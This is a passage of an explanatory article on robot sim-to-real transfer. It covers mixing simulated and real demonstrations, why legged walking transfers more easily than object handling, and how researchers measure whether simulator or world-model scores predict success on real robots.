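If the encoder is trained successfully, it gives the policy similar inputs for simulated and real images. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by using depth images, which contain no colours or textures for the simulator to render incorrectly.

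Making simulated images match real ones doesn't correct errors in simulated friction or delay, and it can make a policy perform worse when those errors are present. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, tested this by training policies in two simulators, one standing in for the real world, to push a T-shaped block into place. Making the two simulators' images identical helped when their physics was the same, but lowered the success rate when it differed. Adding a label identifying the simulator raised the rate again.

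Levine predicted this problem for models that can't tell surrogate data from real data. Labelling the data as surrogate or real is an easy fix, and it suggests that hiding the difference was never necessary.

### Learning on the robot after transfer

A laboratory can also train a policy in simulation first and then continue training it on the robot. In the simplest version, called fine-tuning, the policy learns from simulated demonstrations and then from real ones. Wei and colleagues found that this worked less well than training on both together. This is probably because a network trained on only a few real examples at the end fits them too closely and loses some of what it learned earlier.

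Trial and error on the robot needs some successes to learn from, and a policy transferred from simulation may not provide any. If it always grips the cup too lightly, every attempt scores zero. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proposes transferring policies trained in simulation to explore through varied, informative attempts, instead of a policy that tries to complete the task. The robot runs these exploratory policies to collect data, and a learning algorithm uses the data to find the best task policy.

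The simulator can be less accurate if the policy trained in it only has to explore well. The policy has to get the gripper around the cup and try a range of grips, but it doesn't have to identify the right one. If two of ten possible grip forces would work, picking one of the ten at random succeeds one time in five, whereas moving the whole arm at random might never touch the cup.

Another option is to correct the policy's commands without changing the policy. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how Christiano and colleagues (2016) used the simulator to predict where an action should take the arm, and trained a second network on real movements to find the command that would take the real arm there. This can compensate for a weak or sluggish motor, but not for a simulated movement that was itself a bad choice, such as wedging a fingertip into the wall of a cup.

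All these methods need time on the robot, with somebody to reset the scene and repair whatever breaks. They work best when the policy learned in simulation is already safe enough to run.

### Mixing simulated and real data

Co-training uses simulated and real demonstrations at the same time. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes it as a growing practice among large robot models, which at first relied mainly on real-robot recordings. The training loss is a weighted average,

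L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

where α is the chance that the next training example is a real one. With 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, simply pooling them would make α about 0.02, so researchers often raise it to keep the simulated data from drowning out the rest.

Wei and colleagues in Russ Tedrake's group at MIT tested this on a real arm that used a small cylinder to push the T-shaped block. A person recorded the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. Each policy had 20 attempts.

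| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement possible |

The middle row is the most useful for a laboratory, since 50 real demonstrations plus simulation did almost as well as 150 real demonstrations alone. The right-hand column slightly overstates performance because it gives the best of eight mixtures after only 20 attempts each, and picking the best result exaggerates it for the same reason that picking the best policy in simulation does. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat real data alone.

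More simulated data eventually stopped helping. In their larger experiments, with a second simulator in place of the real world, the average error in the policy's actions followed

error ∝ (simulated demonstrations)^−0.285 × (target-world demonstrations)^−0.587

Doubling the simulated data cut the error by 18%, and doubling the data from the target world cut it by 33%. By this formula, quadrupling the simulated data reduces the error about as much as doubling the target-world data. That is worthwhile when simulated demonstrations need hardly any human labour. But the exponents apply only to this task, and the error seemed to level off at the largest amounts of data.

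Wei and colleagues also studied how mixing simulated and real demonstrations helps. A simple classifier using the last layer of one policy's network could tell simulated scenes from real ones 74% of the time, so the layer held some information about which kind of scene the policy was in. On the real robot, most of the policy's actions resembled the real demonstrations, although its training data contained ten times as many simulated ones. Its actions resembled simulated examples mainly in positions that the real demonstrations didn't cover.

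Levine is therefore right that a policy learns to distinguish simulation from reality, but simulated data can still be valuable even then. The result comes from small networks trained for one task, so it doesn't settle his further claim that simulated data becomes less useful as models get stronger.

*Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) reports results that fit the same explanation. Adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones raised success from 52% to 86%, with the largest gains in conditions the real data didn't cover. Basing the simulated world on the real one added 18 percentage points on average, and basing the simulated behaviour on real behaviour added 10.

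Accurate physics seems to matter more than realistic pictures. When Wei and colleagues removed the last physical differences between their two simulators, the policy did 15.5% better, but removing the last visual differences made it slightly worse. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) also calls the physics gap much more challenging than the visual one. Wei and colleagues tested pushing, though, which depends heavily on friction, and a task such as sorting objects by colour might give the opposite result.

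A simulator's main strength is that a robot can fail in it any number of times, and copying demonstrations doesn't use this. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) therefore trains vision-language-action models by reinforcement learning in simulation, and uses real demonstrations to keep them from drifting towards behaviour that works only there. This would directly address the problem of models exploiting simulator errors, as long as the demonstrations cover the situations where the errors occur.

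### Why walking transfers more easily than handling objects

Walking learned in simulation often transfers directly to robots. In 2025, Figure's humanoid walked with a controller trained in simulation, and Zakka and colleagues moved controllers from simulation to several legged robots. In 2026, the SuperMimic policy ran on a real Unitree G1. Aljalbout and colleagues credit fast parallel simulation with robust walking on difficult ground and with drones that beat human champions in races. They list contact, soft materials and variation between materials among the remaining problems.

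The difference comes mostly from what a simulator has to get right.

| | Walking on a firm floor | Gripping an unfamiliar cup | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs an accurate model | The robot | The robot and the cup | The robot and every part of the towel |
| Numbers needed to locate the object | None | 6 | About 7,500, for a grid of 50 by 50 points |
| Where contact matters | Under the feet | At small patches on the fingertips | At the gripper, on the table and between layers of cloth |
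| After a small error | The next step can correct it | The cup may slip or tip over | Later folds start from the wrong shape |

Engineers can measure a humanoid's motors once and use the results to simulate walking on any firm floor, but each cupboard a kitchen robot opens holds new objects that they have not measured.

Tasks also differ in how much error they tolerate. A foot that lands a centimetre from its target usually causes no trouble, but a plug that is a few millimetres out doesn't go in. Walking also allows for recovery, as with the cup that the robot can pick up again. If the robot stumbles but stays on its feet, it loses only a little time, and the controller can try again with the next step.

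Simulation has worked for more difficult objects, such as World Labs' cords and cables, when developers first rebuilt the particular task in simulation. This takes much more work per task than a walking controller does.

Handling objects is difficult for reasons besides the reality gap. Cameras can't measure how hard a finger is pressing, and many robots have no good sense of touch, so a policy trained entirely on real data would have some of the same trouble as one trained in simulation. GPT-6 Astra struggled with cloth and precise contact on real robots even though, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it never trained in a robot simulator.

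How hard a task is to simulate depends more on what the robot touches than on whether it uses legs or hands. Walking across a mattress poses much the same modelling problem as folding a towel, because both materials deform. Moving identical steel blocks with a gripper is nearly as easy to simulate as walking on concrete.

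## Whether results in simulation predict results on robots

A laboratory that uses a simulator to choose between policies needs the simulator to rank them correctly, but it can tolerate scores that are too high. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Policy | On the robot | Simulator with inflated scores | Simulator with the right average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 75% | 55% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 50% |
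| C | 50% | 88% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 95% | 35% |
| Average | 45% | 84.5% | 45% |

The simulator with inflated scores is about 40 points too high, but a laboratory that picks its top scorer gets D, which is also the best policy on the robot. The other simulator has the right average and scores every policy closer to the robot's results, but its top scorer is A, which succeeds half as often as D on the robot.

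### Putting a number on agreement

Predictivity means how well simulated scores forecast real ones. Researchers usually measure it with the Pearson correlation:

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ is policy i's score in simulation, yᵢ is its score on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. An r near 1 means the points lie close to a rising straight line, and an r near 0 means simulated scores are little help in predicting real ones. For the invented scores, r is above 0.99 for the inflated simulator and −0.99 for the one with the right average.

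Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that r can be low even when the order is right, if the points lie on a curve. It can also swing widely because of noise when all the policies are about equally good. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the ranks, so curves don't matter. But it treats a swap between two nearly equal policies like a swap between a good one and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation:

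MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ| × wrongᵢⱼ )

N is the number of policies, and wrongᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The measure is the average, over all policies, of the largest gap in real success between a policy and any other that the simulator misorders it with. It is 0 for the inflated scores in the table and 0.25 for the others.

Most studies compare only four to nine policies, so chance can greatly affect the correlation they find between simulated and real results. If six policies give a correlation of 0.9, the standard 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.33 to 0.99. With twenty policies, it would run from 0.76 to 0.96.

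Some researchers pool tasks to get more data points for the correlation between simulated and real success rates, but this can make a simulator look better than it is. Suppose policies X and Y succeed at opening a drawer 90% and 80% of the time on the robot, and at inserting a plug 20% and 10% of the time. A simulator gives 80% and 90% for the drawer and 10% and 20% for the plug. The correlation over the four points is 0.96 because the drawer is easier than the plug both in simulation and on the robot, yet the simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 method-task pairs, but sensibly also reports the order of the methods within each task.

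### A room and its copy

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of this question, tested nine navigation policies in a real room and in a simulated copy. The researchers put tall cardboard boxes in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres and scanned three arrangements with a 3D camera. A small wheeled robot had to drive to given coordinates and stop within 20 centimetres of them. Each policy made 45 runs on the robot and 45 in the Habitat simulator. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

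Kadian and colleagues began with nearly the same settings as the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation. The correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot was 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while success on the robot varied widely. With a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, but nine of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the robot. The competition might well have had a different winner if it had been run on real robots.

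Much of the trouble came from one collision rule. An agent that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it instead of stopping, as characters do in many video games to make steering easier for players. The policies had learned to exploit this rule by pushing against an obstacle, sliding around it and continuing on the other side. The program measured the agent's route as a straight line between its positions before and after the slide, even if that line went through the wall. The real robot's bump sensors forced it to stop at first contact.

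Kadian and colleagues then looked for the test simulator settings that gave the highest correlation. Without changing the policies, they tried the simulator with and without sliding and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. With no sliding and no random error, the correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844. The correlation for the score that rewards short routes rose to 0.875, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five.

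The improvement has a clear physical cause, so it is probably real. But the correlation of 0.844 is probably too high for policies the researchers hadn't tested, because they used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to calculate the correlation. Its 95% interval is also wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, so the simulated errors were probably of the wrong kind if zero random error worked best, as Kadian and colleagues acknowledge. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) adds that the room was very simple, with large boxes, an even floor and no doors.

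### When less detail worked better

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, tested whether more detailed physics leads to better predictions. They used policies that tell a four-legged robot how fast to walk and turn. In their detailed simulation, a controller converted these commands into forces at the leg joints, and a physics engine updated the scene 240 times per simulated second. Their simple simulation did not model walking. It moved the robot directly to where the command would have taken it, unless something was in the way.

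They then tried the policies on Spot, a robot from Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby not used in training. The policies from the simple simulation reached the goal in every run. Of the policies from the detailed simulation, those from Habitat reached it in 40% of 15 runs, and those from another simulator, iGibson, in about 67% of 15. In simulation, the Habitat policies had scored 60% and the iGibson policies 20%, the reverse of their order on the robot, though 15 runs are too few to be sure of the real order.

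Truong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that simple simulation is fast, so policies trained in it learned from ten times as many steps in less than half the time. The second is that policies trained with detailed physics fit one simulator's physics too closely. For one robot, these policies succeeded in 49.8% of runs in Habitat with detailed physics but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine.

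The detailed simulation was not especially accurate, however, because Boston Dynamics doesn't publish Spot's leg controller and the simulated robot had to walk with a different one. The real Spot could already walk well, so the policy only had to decide where to go. Truong and colleagues say that the simple approach won't work for learning to walk or for dexterous handling, where the task itself is to control contact forces. They also found that they could easily improve the simple simulation by recording 6,000 of Spot's movements and adding the typical errors, which made the policy's routes on the real robot about five percentage points more efficient.

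A more recent navigation study, *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), shows how hard it is to interpret a small gap between simulation and reality. A Spot robot searched a university floor for objects such as a fridge, a laptop and a whiteboard marker. It found the right object in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with a reported 53.9% in simulation. In two of the failures, the operator stopped the robot as it tried to walk through a glass wall. In five others, it entered an off-limits area.

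The small gap of 8.4 points is weak evidence that simulation predicts real results, because the two tests differed in most respects. The simulated searches took place in scanned homes and involved six large or medium-sized objects, while the real ones included small objects and used vision software that the researchers had changed to make it fast enough. Spot succeeded in 75% of trials with large objects and 28% with small ones, so a different choice of objects could have produced a very different gap. The study also tested only one policy, so it can't show whether policies rank in the same order in simulation and on robots.

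In simulation, this policy had beaten an older one by 3% in relative terms. If that refers to the success rate, the difference is about 1.6 percentage points. An experiment on a robot would need roughly 16,000 trials with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

### Why better robots are harder to test

Eric Jang, a roboticist who worked at Google in 2021, changed his mind about simulators because of the cost of testing. He had just spent three years on a project whose team avoided them and worked mostly with real robots. He had reasoned that real rooms get untidy by themselves, whereas somebody has to program the mess into a simulator. A researcher who wants a robot to handle a Rubik's cube can buy one, but modelling a cube that twists properly may take weeks.

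The project succeeded, but the robot's range of skills made it difficult to test. If a kitchen robot can do 1,000 tasks and each needs 100 two-minute trials, testing one version takes more than 3,300 hours. Jang considered testing on a single dish, such as banana bread, but a new version might make better banana bread and lose the ability to stir-fry. He concluded that researchers studying general-purpose robots need a way to evaluate policies without running them on a robot, and that simulators built from real data were the most promising option.

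Jang's argument is weaker when a laboratory only needs to know the overall success rate. A thousand trials on randomly chosen tasks measure that rate to within about three percentage points, whether the robot can do ten tasks or ten thousand. A laboratory can therefore use real robots to find out which of two policies is better on average, as long as the difference is fairly large. He objects that a researcher can't tell from an average what to fix. Finding out which of a thousand tasks has got worse takes a huge number of trials, and simulation is the only practical way to run them.

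Researchers have to check a simulator against a real robot before they can trust its results, and a simulator that covers a thousand tasks needs far more checking than one that covers ten.

### Simulated tests for policies that handle objects

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for policies trained on data from real robots. These policies had never trained in the simulator, so they could not have learned to exploit its faults as the wall-sliding agents did.

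SIMPLER only approximates the real scenes. Li and colleagues used system identification to match the simulated arm to the real one. Before that, the simulated arm missed a drink can that the real arm had picked up. They then placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied the colours and textures of the real objects and robot.

"Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation" compared the success rates of six policies in simulation and on Google's robot. Across three kinds of task, the correlation between the two averaged 0.92. A simpler method, which checks how closely a policy's actions match recorded ones, gave a correlation of 0.31 with success on the robot. However, three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, including one that had barely been trained, so some of the comparisons were easy.

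More impressively, Li and colleagues used simulation to predict a weakness that they then confirmed on a real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour and texture of the robot's arm, and another policy, RT-1-X, was less so. When they wrapped the real robot's arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. A simulator can therefore be useful for finding unsuspected weaknesses even if its scores are inaccurate.

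Matching only part of a simulated scene's appearance to the real one can make simulation a worse predictor than no matching at all. In a test of three policies on a drawer task, the rank violation was 0.087 with no visual matching and 0.050 with full matching. With a real background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched robot, it rose to 0.142. Li and colleagues suspect that the inconsistency confused the policies.

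SIMPLER has become worse at predicting results on real robots as policies have changed. *AutoEval* (2025) found that an automated system that tests policies on a real robot agreed with human-run tests better than SIMPLER did. *PolaRiS* (2025) says that SIMPLER's results don't correlate strongly with results on real robots for recent general-purpose policies.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) provides the most useful comparison. It covers five recent vision-language-action models, nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and checked whether the five models ranked in the same order in each simulator as on the robot. The table gives Spearman's ρ.

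| Simulator | Changed appearance | Changed layout | Reworded instruction | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the models in the same order as tests on real robots when the instructions changed, but did no better than chance when the appearance changed. SIMPLER had the lowest average but did best on appearance, which its builders had worked hardest to match. A single figure for how well a simulator predicts real results can therefore hide large differences between kinds of change.

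These figures are noisy too. A random ordering of five policies reaches a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Each model made only about 45 real attempts for each kind of change, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 15 points either way, and some of the real rankings may be wrong.

The average for REALM rose from 0.70 to 0.875 after the researchers trained each policy on a small amount of simulator data. The training probably removed failures caused only by unfamiliar images and controls. But a laboratory that does this is testing an altered copy of the policy, and the researchers warn that too much of this training hides how well a policy copes with new situations.

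Newer tests rely on scanned scenes. *PolaRiS* reports strong correlations between simulated and real results for its own scenes, including for policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports the same for soft objects, in scenes that start from a phone scan of the workspace. SIMPLER also had strong correlations in its builders' first tests, so the newer tests will be more convincing once other laboratories try them on later policies.

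### Learned simulators as judges

A learned simulator, or world model, could spare researchers the work of building a scene for every task. To be useful for judging a policy, it has to show failure when the robot would fail. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldOracle*. They gave seven world models the first image of a real recording and the commands that followed, then compared the generated video with what had happened. The recordings cover fruit picking, towel hanging, water pouring and drawer pulling. In the recordings made by human operators, about 40% of the attempts failed, so a model that always predicted success would do badly.

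In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. Duan and colleagues don't count how often each model made this mistake, but they did score how well each model kept the arm and the object in the right place. On one robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm during the first 30 seconds, and 45.4 for the object it was handling. All seven models followed the arm, or in some tests a human hand, better than the object. This makes sense, because the commands largely determine where an arm goes, whereas the fruit's position depends on whether the grip holds.

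The models also became less accurate as the recordings went on. The best one, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 for showing the right outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole recordings of about two minutes. Cosmos 3's score fell from 53.1 to 33.4. GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage on this robot because its earlier training used a closely related robot from the same maker.

False successes don't always change how policies rank. If a world model shows half of all failures as successes, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time on a real robot scores 60%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 90%. The order is the same, although the difference shrinks from 60 points to 30.

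Policies can rank differently in the model than on the robot if the model shows some kinds of failure as successes more often than others. Suppose one policy succeeds on the robot half the time and otherwise just misses the cup. If the model shows 60% of those near misses as successes, the policy will score 80%. A better policy succeeds on the robot 60% of the time and otherwise stops far from the cup. The model shows those failures correctly, so this policy scores 60%, and the laboratory would pick the worse one.

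*DreamTrue* (2026) found something like this uneven error. Ordinary world models overrated weak policies by showing failed grasps as successful. Strong policies failed less often, so the models had fewer failures to misrepresent. Training the model further to follow commands more faithfully cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a world model with the opposite fault, which underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly. But both studies compared the learned simulator with a hand-written one, so neither shows that simulated results match results on a robot.

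In some comparisons, simulated results closely track results on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of 0.002 for six general-purpose policies, each with 90 real sessions. A world model generated a video for each session from the session's first image and the policy's commands, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

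This shows that the model can reproduce success rates, but it doesn't yet save any robot time, because the commands came from past robot sessions. The commands may also reveal the outcome. A robot that misses a cup usually goes back for it, so a model that receives commands for another attempt could infer that the previous one failed. If the policy instead chose its commands from the generated images, a false success would make it continue as though the robot were holding the cup.

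*PlayWorld* (2026) comes closer to the intended use. It ran each policy 20 times on a robot and 50 times in the world model, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.877. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) also found that its model preserved the ranking of policies, although the model had trouble with realistic object movement.

These results are compatible with the poor scores for objects in WorldOracle, because a ranking averages over many attempts. In *WorldLine* (2026), verdicts based on the best model were right for 74% of individual attempts. If errors are equally likely for successes and failures, policies that succeed 40% and 60% of the time will appear to succeed about 45% and 55% of the time, so enough attempts would still show which is better. But a model like this can't be trusted to predict the outcome of a particular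 attempt, such as whether a robot will drop a pan of hot oil.

### What would justify trusting a simulator

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes judging a learned simulator mainly by how well its results agree with a robot's, and *GigaWorld-1* reports that convincing pictures matter less for this than staying consistent over long attempts and responding correctly to commands. The same standard makes sense for hand-written simulators. A trustworthy test of agreement would need several things that most of these studies lack:

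1. The researchers fix the simulator's settings before they see how the test policies do on the robot. If they tune it on nine policies, they check it on others.
2. They include about twenty policies from several laboratories, some of them close in quality and some newer than the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw.
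3. Simulated and real attempts start from the same positions, and the policy reacts to what it sees in the simulator instead of replaying recorded commands.
4. People judge success on the robot without knowing which policy is running. They also check a sample of the verdicts on simulated attempts, particularly near misses.
5. The researchers report the order within each task and kind of change, and give most weight to mistakes between policies that clearly differ on the robot.

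Testing twenty policies on one task, with 100 two-minute trials each, would take one robot about 67 hours. A hundred trials per policy is enough to separate most policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points, but not those that differ by five. A well-funded laboratory could do this for a few dozen tasks. If the robot had a thousand skills, the laboratory would have to test a random sample of tasks and accept that the simulator may be wrong about some of the rest.

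Researchers could use a simulator shown to predict results on robots to discard weak policies and identify tasks that need closer study, which is roughly the role that Li and colleagues intend for SIMPLER. The final choice should still involve tests on a robot, because the top scorer among many versions may rank first because of simulator errors. A few hundred real trials of the last two or three candidates would catch the worst of these ranking mistakes.
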